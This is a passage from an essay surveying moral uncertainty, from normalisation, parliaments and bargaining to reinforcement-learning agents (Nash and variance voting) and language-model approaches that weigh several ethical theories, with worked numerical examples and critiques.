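| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that mostly affects humans | 15 | 9 |
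| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose the two theories have equal credence. With only the first three proposals, normalising by variance selects the disease project. Neither theory ranks the rat experiments above any other proposal, but including them increases the variance of the first theory's values. This shrinks that theory's normalised differences among the other three proposals, so cash transfers narrowly win.

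Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the variance only among options that no other option beats under every theory. The original proposal also avoids the problem, by measuring the variance across all possible options. But there are infinitely many of those, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has an obviously principled way to weight them.

Hedden has a more basic objection to equal ranges. If we could create ten billion people on another planet, each less happy than the average person on Earth by the equivalent of a hangnail, the total view would count this as an enormous gain and the average view as a tiny loss. Equalising the range assumes that the choice matters equally under both views, and Hedden sees no reason to believe that.

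### Parliaments and bargains

Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that a morally uncertain person could imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. In Newberry and Ord's version, the delegates trade votes and propose compromises before voting. They believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote, so even a small group has bargaining power. But the option with the most votes always wins, which prevents a fringe option from winning by luck.

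Kira's four theories would have 40, 30, 10 and 20 delegates in the parliament. Sixty delegates strongly oppose the pork pie, ten strongly oppose the clams and none strongly opposes the curry, so Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on curry. A theory's number of seats doesn't depend on how high it rates the stakes, which gives the method some protection against swamping.

Nobody can calculate what the parliament's delegates would agree on. Newberry and Ord concede that a full set of rules might be as hard to find as the ideal form of government. The parliament's preferences can also be cyclic. If three equally credible theories rank the options A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, two-thirds majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Convening the parliament separately for each decision can therefore lead to a series of choices that is worse than an available alternative according to every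 theory. A single session covering a lifetime of decisions would prevent this but would be far too complicated to use.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the imagined debate with a formula from bargaining theory, the asymmetric Nash solution. It selects the option that maximises

$$\prod_i \left(u_i(a) - d_i\right)^{p_i}$$

Here $u_i(a)$ is the option's value under theory $i$, and $d_i$ is the value of the "disagreement point", the outcome if there is no agreement. Multiplying one theory's values by 100 multiplies every option's score by the same factor, so the choice doesn't depend on the units. If Susan uses the worst result under each theory as the disagreement point, splitting the vial scores $\sqrt{49 \times 48}$, or about 48.5. The other two options each score 0 because each is the worst result under one of the theories.

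When people bargain, the disagreement point is what happens if talks break down. Moral theories can't negotiate, so the person has to choose the point, and some choices let a theory with a credence of 1% determine the outcome. The method also depends on what counts as one decision. Suppose a woman must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to local homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism, under which the donation matters far more than the killing, and common-sense morality, under which the reverse is true. If she treats the two choices as one decision, she refuses to kill and donates to reduce extinction risk, following each theory on the choice that matters more under it. If she treats them as separate decisions, the formula requires a coin flip for each.

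Bargaining also seems to explain why many people who are torn between two causes divide their donations. But a donor would satisfy the formula equally well by tossing a suitably weighted coin and giving everything to the winning cause, which few such donors would accept. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that their proposal is worse than at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. They think the best reason to resist that conclusion is that their proposal partly protects against swamping.

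### Does moral uncertainty matter at all?

These difficulties lead Hedden to the more radical conclusion that what a person ought to do may depend on the true moral theory and on their beliefs about the facts, but not on their moral beliefs. Hedden gives three reasons why moral ignorance might differ from factual ignorance. First, if careful thought alone can establish the basic moral truths, they are never out of reach in the way the contents of a pill bottle can be. Second, someone who hedges to minimise expected wrongness seems to care about rightness in the abstract, whereas a good person cares about honesty and other people's welfare. Third, sincere moral error may not excuse people. Elizabeth Harman argues that protesters who harass women outside abortion clinics are to blame even if they came to their views responsibly.

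MacAskill and colleagues reply that a good person can care about welfare and also about whether they are doing right. Without the second concern, learning that an act was wrong would give them no reason to change. They also give the example of Jane, who would enjoy foie gras and risotto equally and thinks that animals probably don't matter morally. If she orders the foie gras, she risks doing wrong and gains nothing.

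Podgorski gives a counterexample in *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*. An angel who knows what is good and never lies gives Heloise a box and tells her that something very good will happen if she opens it. The box contains one of two imaginary animals, an azzip or a buzzip. Under Theory A, releasing an azzip is worth +1 and releasing a buzzip −2, and under Theory B the values are swapped. Heloise gives each theory a credence of 0.5, and Theory A happens to be true.

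Since she can't tell which theory the angel was following, she also gives each animal a probability of 0.5. If only her factual uncertainty matters, opening the box is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, so she should leave it shut, even though she is certain that opening it would be good. A version of expected choiceworthiness that treats the two uncertainties as independent gives the same wrong answer, but it is easily fixed by using the probability of each animal *given* each theory. If Theory A is true the box holds an azzip, and if Theory B is true it holds a buzzip, so opening it is worth +1 either way. Hedden could answer that Heloise should have worked out that Theory A is true and inferred that the box holds an azzip, but hardly anyone is that certain about ethics.

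A different objection, from Brian Weatherson, is that a person may also be unsure which rule for moral uncertainty is correct, then unsure how to handle that uncertainty, and so on without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Philip Trammell has proved that, under fairly strong assumptions, the competing rules agree on the best option at high enough levels of this regress. Real people's beliefs may not meet those assumptions.

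### What would count as evidence

A person's preferences affect what the person does, so a robot can learn about them from behaviour. Moral theories, however, come from argument. Philosophers propose them, compare them with intuitions about particular cases, and adjust both until they fit together.

There is no agreed observation model for this process. Suppose someone has a strong intuition that it is wrong to kill one person to save five. To apply Bayes' rule, they would need to know how probable that intuition is if utilitarianism is true and if it is false. A utilitarian may expect people to have the intuition in either case, because of their upbringing, and so learn nothing from it. An opponent may think people have it because they can recognise a wrong, and so greatly lower their credence in utilitarianism. By contrast, anyone can settle the bet about the digit of π by calculating it.

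Ordinary observations can still be evidence about moral theories if you trust somebody's moral judgement. In another of Podgorski's examples, a friend who is wiser than you spends her Saturdays volunteering for whatever cause she considers worthiest. If you find her at a homeless shelter, you have some reason to favour theories that give priority to relieving poverty. But you first have to decide that she is wise about morality, and people who hold different theories will disagree about who is.

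This also makes it hard to calculate what moral reflection is worth. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that Susan should pay $5 for a letter from her future self explaining the view of chimpanzees she reached after long thought. A letter certain to be right would raise the expected choiceworthiness of her decision from 73.5 to 75. To value a letter that might be wrong, she would need to know how often long thought leads people to the moral truth, and there are no known answers to check against.

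Evidence about scale is even harder to find for moral theories. Under Boltzmann rationality with a fixed $\beta$, a person's choices give some evidence of how strong their preferences are. But if two moral theories differ only in that one assigns 100 times as much value to everything, they recommend the same act in every situation, including every gamble, so intuitions about what to do in particular cases can't favour one over the other. Yet the choice between them can reverse what a morally uncertain person should do.

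## Reinforcement learning under moral uncertainty

Unlike Susan, who makes one decision about one vial, a robot takes many small actions, each of which changes its later choices. Most philosophical work on moral uncertainty doesn't cover such sequences of actions. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) built the first working agents that handle them. They represent each moral theory as a reward function and give the theory a fixed credence, and the agent learns by trial and error to act on all the theories together.

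Kyle Bogosian had proposed the general idea slightly earlier, in 2017, without running experiments. Bogosian argued that because moral philosophers disagree so widely, designers should make machines uncertain about morality and have them choose by a voting procedure that MacAskill had developed.

If the moral theories share a unit, the designer can add up their rewards, weighted by credence, and train the agent on the total in the ordinary way. Ecoffet and Lehman focus on theories with no common unit. They want each theory to have a "proportional say", meaning its influence depends on the credence in it, not on the size of its rewards.

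### Why a sequence of choices is harder

In the philosophical proposals, an option is a complete course of events. But the value of a robot's action depends on what the robot does next, which depends on all the theories.

Ecoffet and Lehman illustrate this with a trolley problem on a small grid. A runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent pushes a large man onto the track, and to reach him the agent must first lie to a guard. Lying does not affect the utilitarian reward. The deontological reward penalises breaking moral rules, with a small penalty for lying and a large one for pushing the man. Lying and then not pushing is therefore worse than doing nothing, because it lowers the deontological reward without changing the utilitarian one.

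Standard Q-learning often produces that plan. It scores each action as if the best possible action will follow, so the utilitarian score for lying assumes that the push comes next. The score is high enough to win the vote for the lie, but the deontological objection to pushing then wins at the next step. The remedy is to score each action under the policy $\pi$ that the agent really follows, which is the compromise among the theories:

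$$Q_i(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma_i^t\, W_i(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

$W_i$ is the choiceworthiness of a single step under theory $i$, and $\gamma_i$ is that theory's discount factor.

### Nash voting

One of the two algorithms gives each theory a voter, a separate neural network that tries to collect as much of that theory's choiceworthiness as it can. An episode, meaning one complete run of the task, goes as follows:

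1. Every voter starts with the same budget.
2. At each step, every voter assigns a positive or negative number to each available action.
3. The agent multiplies these votes by the credences, adds them up and takes the action with the highest total.
4. Each voter pays for the size of its votes, positive or negative. If it bids more than it has left, the agent scales its votes down to fit, and it has nothing for the rest of the episode.

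The voters train against one another, ideally until they reach a Nash equilibrium, in which none could do better by changing only its own votes.

Credence multiplies a theory's votes rather than its budget, because multiplying the budget can give a theory more influence when it is split into several versions. This happens if larger votes use disproportionately more of the budget. Suppose that a vote uses an amount of budget equal to its square, and that utilitarianism and deontology get budgets of 0.6 and 0.4. Their largest possible votes are then 0.77 and 0.63, so utilitarianism wins. If the designer splits deontology into two versions with budgets of 0.2 each, they can cast 0.45 each, or 0.89 together, and deontology wins although nobody's moral views have changed. Multiplying the votes by credence avoids this.

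Nash voting can fail to select compromises. In the double trolley problem, five people are on the main track. The agent can push a large man onto the track, switch the trolley to a track with two people on it, or do nothing. The utilitarian reward counts everyone harmed, while the deontological reward counts only harm that the agent causes and treats pushing as much worse than switching.

| Action | Utilitarian value | Deontological value | Utilitarian, normalised | Deontological, normalised |
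|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | 0.98 | −1.37 |
| Switch | −2 | −1 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 | −1.37 | 0.98 |

Nash voting never selects switching, the obvious compromise. Suppose the credence in utilitarianism is 0.6 and each voter has a budget of 1, with each vote using up an amount equal to its size. The utilitarian voter uses its whole budget to vote for pushing, which gives 0.6 when weighted by credence. The deontological voter can use its weighted 0.4 to vote for switching, against pushing or both, but pushing still finishes 0.2 ahead, so the utilitarian voter has no reason to compromise. If the credences are reversed, the agent does nothing.

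The algorithm can also ignore how much is at stake. In the classic trolley problem, the only choice is whether to switch the trolley from a track with $X$ people on it to a track with one. The theory with more credence determined the outcome whether $X$ was small or large, because both voters spent their whole budgets on the only decision they faced.

Tactical voting causes both faults, and both are less severe when the voters have less information. When an episode contained two trolley problems and the voters couldn't foresee the second, they saved some of their budget if few people were at risk in the first. When the voters trained without knowing which theory they would face, the agent sometimes chose the compromise.

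### Variance voting

The other algorithm doesn't let the voters be tactical. It calculates what each theory prefers and converts the preferences into votes by the normalisation that Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord favour for single decisions. With $k$ actions available, let $\delta_i(s,a)$ be the difference between $Q_i(s,a)$ and its average over those actions. The variance is

$$\sigma_i^2 = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_a \delta_i(s,a)^2\right]$$

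where the expectation covers all the states that the agent meets. If $p_i$ is the credence in theory $i$, the agent takes the action that maximises

$$\sum_i p_i\, \frac{\delta_i(s,a)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero when a theory is indifferent between all actions. After each training step, the agent moves its estimate of $Q_i(s,a)$ towards $W_i(s,a,s') + \gamma_i Q_i(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action it will actually take next, and updates its estimate of $\sigma_i^2$. Ecoffet and Lehman prove that Nash voters end up casting these same votes if they may only rescale and shift their true preferences, the cost of a vote is its square, and the sequence of states is fixed.

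The last two columns of the table give the normalised values for the double trolley problem, treated as a single decision. Let $c$ be the credence in deontology. Switching scores 0.39 whatever $c$ is. Pushing scores $0.98(1-c) - 1.37c$, which is lower than 0.39 once $c$ is above 0.25, and doing nothing scores higher than switching only when $c$ is above 0.75. The agent therefore switches whenever $c$ is between 0.25 and 0.75. With ten people on the main track, that range widens to between 0.12 and 0.77.

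The two theories happen to have the same variance here, so adding up the raw values would give the same answer as variance voting. But if the deontological values were written in units a tenth of the size, as −40, −10 and 0, the raw sum would favour switching only for $c$ between 0.03 and 0.23, while the result of variance voting would not change.

Because $\sigma_i^2$ is an average over many states, the agent can respond to the stakes even when it has only two options. Normalising each two-option decision separately would always favour the theory with more credence, whatever the stakes. In the classic trolley problem, treated as a single choice with $X$ spread evenly between 1 and 10 in training, an agent using the average switches to save two people only if its credence in utilitarianism is above 84%, but switches to save ten if that credence is above 37%.

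This average also bears on an objection in Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022). Suppose an agent with equal credence in two theories is about to read a new argument, which will raise its credence in one of them to 0.6. It will then choose between a safe act, worth 4 under both theories, and a risky act, worth 5 under the theory that gained credence and 1 under the other. If the agent normalises each decision separately, it will take the risky act whichever theory gains. But if a theory is true, it has a 60% chance of being the one that gains, so the expected value of this plan under each theory is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, which is worse than the 4 from always choosing the safe act.

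Averaging the variance over the two possible decisions fixes this case. Both theories then have the same $\sigma_i$, so the agent compares 0.6 × 1 with 0.4 × 3 and plays safe. Gustafsson rejects repairs of this kind because they make a choice depend on options that the agent can no longer reach. The trolley agent has that problem too. If $X$ had ranged up to 100 in training, switching for ten people would require a credence in utilitarianism of 86% instead of 37%, although the decision is the same.

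Variance voting may also never settle, because the variances depend on which states the agent visits and the agent's choices depend on the variances. Ecoffet and Lehman construct an example in which taking either branch increases the variance of the theory that favours it. This weakens that theory's vote, so the agent switches to the other branch, and the cycle repeats. In their experiments, however, variance voting was nearly always stable, while Nash voting often was not. They trained each agent only once, and where the results kept shifting, they chose the plot they thought most representative. The exact boundaries between decisions are therefore less reliable than the general pattern.

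### Why some flaw is unavoidable

The most serious fault of variance voting appeared when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action to the classic problem. This action harms a great many people, and both theories rank it last.

| Action | Utilitarian value | Deontological value |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | −1 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −$X$ | 0 |
| Doomsday | −300 | −10 |

The agent never chose doomsday, but adding it as an option changed the agent's decision in many cases from switching to doing nothing. With $X = 5$ and the variance calculated over this one decision, the agent needs 89% credence in utilitarianism to switch, up from 50%. Doomsday increases the variance of the utilitarian values far more than that of the deontological ones, which weakens the utilitarian vote, just as the rat experiments weakened one side in the grant-maker's choice.

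Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's remedy of excluding any option that is worse than another under every theory would work here. But the doomsday action would be included again if the agent had even a tiny credence in a third theory that favoured it, a problem that Nash voting doesn't have.

Arrow's theorem, a result about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950, explains why patching one fault tends to create another. It concerns three properties:

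- no single theory, fixed in advance, always decides (non-dictatorship);
- if every theory prefers A to B, the agent doesn't choose B (the Pareto condition);
- adding an option can't change the choice between the existing ones (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

No deterministic voting rule has all three, for the same reason that a moral parliament's preferences can be cyclic. Independence requires the agent to choose between A and B without considering C. Without a common unit, the agent can't compare how much better one option is than the other under each theory. It can only compare the total credence in the theories that favor each option, and the resulting majority preferences may form a cycle. To break the cycle, the agent has to let one theory decide the outcome or let the third option affect the comparison.

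Variance voting satisfies the Pareto condition but violates independence, as the doomsday action shows. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting does the reverse, but they have no proof. Trying to escape the theorem with a rule that involves chance can let an improbable theory trigger an irreversible action. Suppose the agent draws one theory at random at each step, in proportion to credence, and follows it. If a theory with a credence of 0.1% favors shutting down the internet for good, the agent has a 63% chance of doing so within 1,000 steps.

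The theorem applies here only because the theories lack a common scale. If they shared one, the agent could maximise expected choiceworthiness and satisfy all three conditions. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that researchers might infer a scale from what human experts would do when morally uncertain, but this proposal faces Hedden's charge of circularity.

### What the designer has to supply

In these experiments, a moral theory is two or three numbers that the researchers wrote by hand. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) questions the assumption that morality is just one more reward function. Good and bad come in degrees, but on the standard philosophical account an act is either right or wrong. A reward of −4 for pushing and −1 for switching turns a theory of right and wrong into a theory of better and worse. The paper also distinguishes doing what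 is right from doing it for a fitting reason. Someone who gives money to Doctors Without Borders because most doctors have brown eyes hasn't responded properly to the situation, although the money does the same good. A reward based only on states and actions can't distinguish this donation from one made for a fitting reason.

The credences also come from outside the agent, either from the designer's beliefs or from a survey of the people affected. The networks take them as an input, so a designer can change them later without retraining the agent. Ecoffet and Lehman leave for future work how an agent might revise its own credences, so training makes their agent better at pursuing the theories without teaching it which of them is true.

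A survey measures how many people hold a view, not how likely the view is to be correct. Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge, in *Minds and Machines Special Edition*, make this objection to Bogosian. His approach assumes there is a correct moral theory to find, as in science, which many moral theorists would dispute. If the aim is instead to arbitrate fairly between people who disagree, the question is political, and a human could stay involved in the decisions. They add that a procedure built on weights and trade-offs suits consequentialists better than people who think some acts are simply forbidden.

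Some later work explicitly treats credences as a description of society. *Computer Says I Don’t Know* (2021) uses people's choices to infer a small number of classes of people with distinct moral preferences. *Normative Uncertainty and Societal Preferences* applies Borda voting to data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. The method worked well on average, but the result depended heavily on how the researchers formulated the moral principles.

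*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) has owners, regulators or the people affected rank the moral theories, with ties allowed, instead of assigning credences to them. The planner then evaluates each possible outcome of an action in hindsight. An outcome counts against the action if it involves a moral violation that another action would have avoided and had been less likely to cause. The planner picks the action with the lowest probability of such an outcome.

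The test case is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. If he waits two hours for his delivery, he has a 16% chance of surviving. If he steals, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies and a 10% chance that both die. If each death has a utility of −10, the expected utility is −8.4 for waiting and −5 for stealing. A planner that only maximised expected utility would steal, and it would treat a death that Hal caused like any other. The ranking lets a planner treat not stealing as a duty without specifying how many thefts are as bad as one death.

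### Credences that depend on the situation

Surveys use simplified dilemmas in which the consequences of each act are known. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that a machine should adjust the resulting credences to its circumstances. If it has little time or computing power to predict consequences, it should rely less on utilitarianism. If it faces a situation nobody foresaw, such as someone needing an ambulance in a park where vehicles are banned, it should rely less on fixed rules.

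In Szabo and Modgil's example, a firefighting robot in a hospital under blockade can save only one of two rooms. The left room holds insulin that may save many lives if the blockade lasts, and the right room holds an unconscious patient. The survey credences are 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology. Because the robot can't forecast the blockade well, they multiply the utilitarian credence by 0.1 for the left room only. After rescaling to add up to 1, the credences for that room are 0.13 for utilitarianism and 0.87 for deontology, while those for the right room stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

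If the left room is worth 1 and the right room 0 under utilitarianism, and they are worth 0 and 3 under deontology, their adjusted scores are 0.13 and 1.2, so the robot saves the patient. It would do the same without the adjustment, when the scores are 0.6 and 1.2.

The adjustment does matter in another version, which replaces deontology with two-level utilitarianism. Under this theory, an agent follows rules where they exist and calculates consequences where they don't.

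| | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|
| Value under act utilitarianism | 1 | 0 |
| Value under two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 3 |
| Score with the survey credences (0.6 and 0.4) | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Adjusted credences | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.13 and 0.87 |
| Score with the adjusted credences | 2.2 | 2.6 |

Both theories prefer the left room, but the robot goes to the right. Szabo and Modgil prove that a wide class of such adjustments can violate the Pareto condition, including when the agent maximises expected choiceworthiness. They regard this as an instance of Simpson's paradox, not a defect. In a well-known example of the paradox, four of Berkeley's six largest departments admitted women at a higher rate than men, but the university as a whole admitted men at a higher rate, mainly because more women applied to the departments that were hardest to enter.

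I think the Berkeley analogy supports the opposite conclusion. The overall figure was misleading there, and here the right room gets the higher overall score only because the two rooms are weighted differently. A poor forecast also creates uncertainty about facts, which the utilitarian value of the left room can already reflect. The insulin is worth less, for example, if the blockade might end soon. Lowering the credence in utilitarianism instead mistakes uncertainty about what will happen for a reason to give outcomes less moral weight. Szabo and Modgil don't claim that machines should use their particular formulas, and they haven't tested the formulas on a working agent.

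### Language models that speak for the theories

Writing moral rewards by hand is impractical outside toy problems, and language models offer an alternative. *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making* (Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan, 2025) uses GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to evaluate actions from the perspectives of consequentialism, deontology, virtue ethics, care ethics and social justice. In each situation, the model assigns a degree of belief to each available action under each perspective. A formula combines these beliefs into a reward used to fine-tune an agent already trained on its basic task, with a penalty for straying too far from what it learned.

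In one test, a robot crosses a grid to fetch milk and should comfort crying babies on the way without waking sleeping ones. The method did well on both moral goals, though a hand-written reward did better. The method's failures were mostly spatial. For example, the language model might output that a sleeping baby was to the right and that waking it would be wrong, but still select a move to the right because the milk was in that direction.

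In the other test, a car should avoid collisions, stay in its lane and rescue grandmothers trapped in traffic. The handwritten reward made the agent chase grandmothers and collide often, while the language model's reward balanced the goals better. Dubey and colleagues also compared their own formula with a majority vote, the strongest single belief and a plain average. Their formula did best on most of the moral goals, but not on staying in lane.

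That formula comes from engineering, where it merges readings from several sensors. It gives less weight to a sensor whose reading differs from the rest, and it treats agreement as independent confirmation. If all five moral theories favour one action over another by 60 to 40, the combined belief is 88 to 12. Giving less weight to the outlier makes sense when one of five thermometers may be broken, but a moral theory isn't faulty just because it differs from the others, and it may be the only one that rules out a serious wrong. The five judgements also come from one language model given five prompts, so their agreement is weak confirmation. The researchers chose the moral goals themselves, so the tests measure whether the agent's behaviour matches their views on babies and grandmothers, not whether it handles moral uncertainty well.

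The method also requires the model to represent each theory accurately. *MoReBench* (2025) told models which theory to follow and scored their reasoning against lists of criteria. The models averaged 66% for Kant's ethics and 65% for Bentham's utilitarianism, but 58% for Aristotle's virtue ethics and 57% for David Gauthier's contractarianism, which bases morality on bargains between self-interested people. The weakest models scored below 30% on each of the last two. An agent with equal credence in all the theories would still follow some more faithfully than others.

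Training can narrow that gap. *MoralReason* (2025) used reinforcement learning on 680 ambiguous scenarios to teach models to apply utilitarian, deontological or virtue ethics to new cases. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model argued each dilemma from an assigned theory and learned from its own verdicts on which arguments were best. Its decisions became more consistent, but it did no better on separate tests of moral judgement.

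*MET* (2026) lets the language model choose how to handle moral uncertainty in each situation. The options in the prompt include following the most defensible theory, comparing several theories without reducing them to one measure, maximising expected value and choosing the least harmful outcome. Another option is to assign credibility to competing theories and pick the most probable answer. That rule would forbid Susan to split the vial, while maximising expected value would require it, so the choice of method can decide the case before the model has considered any of the moral arguments.
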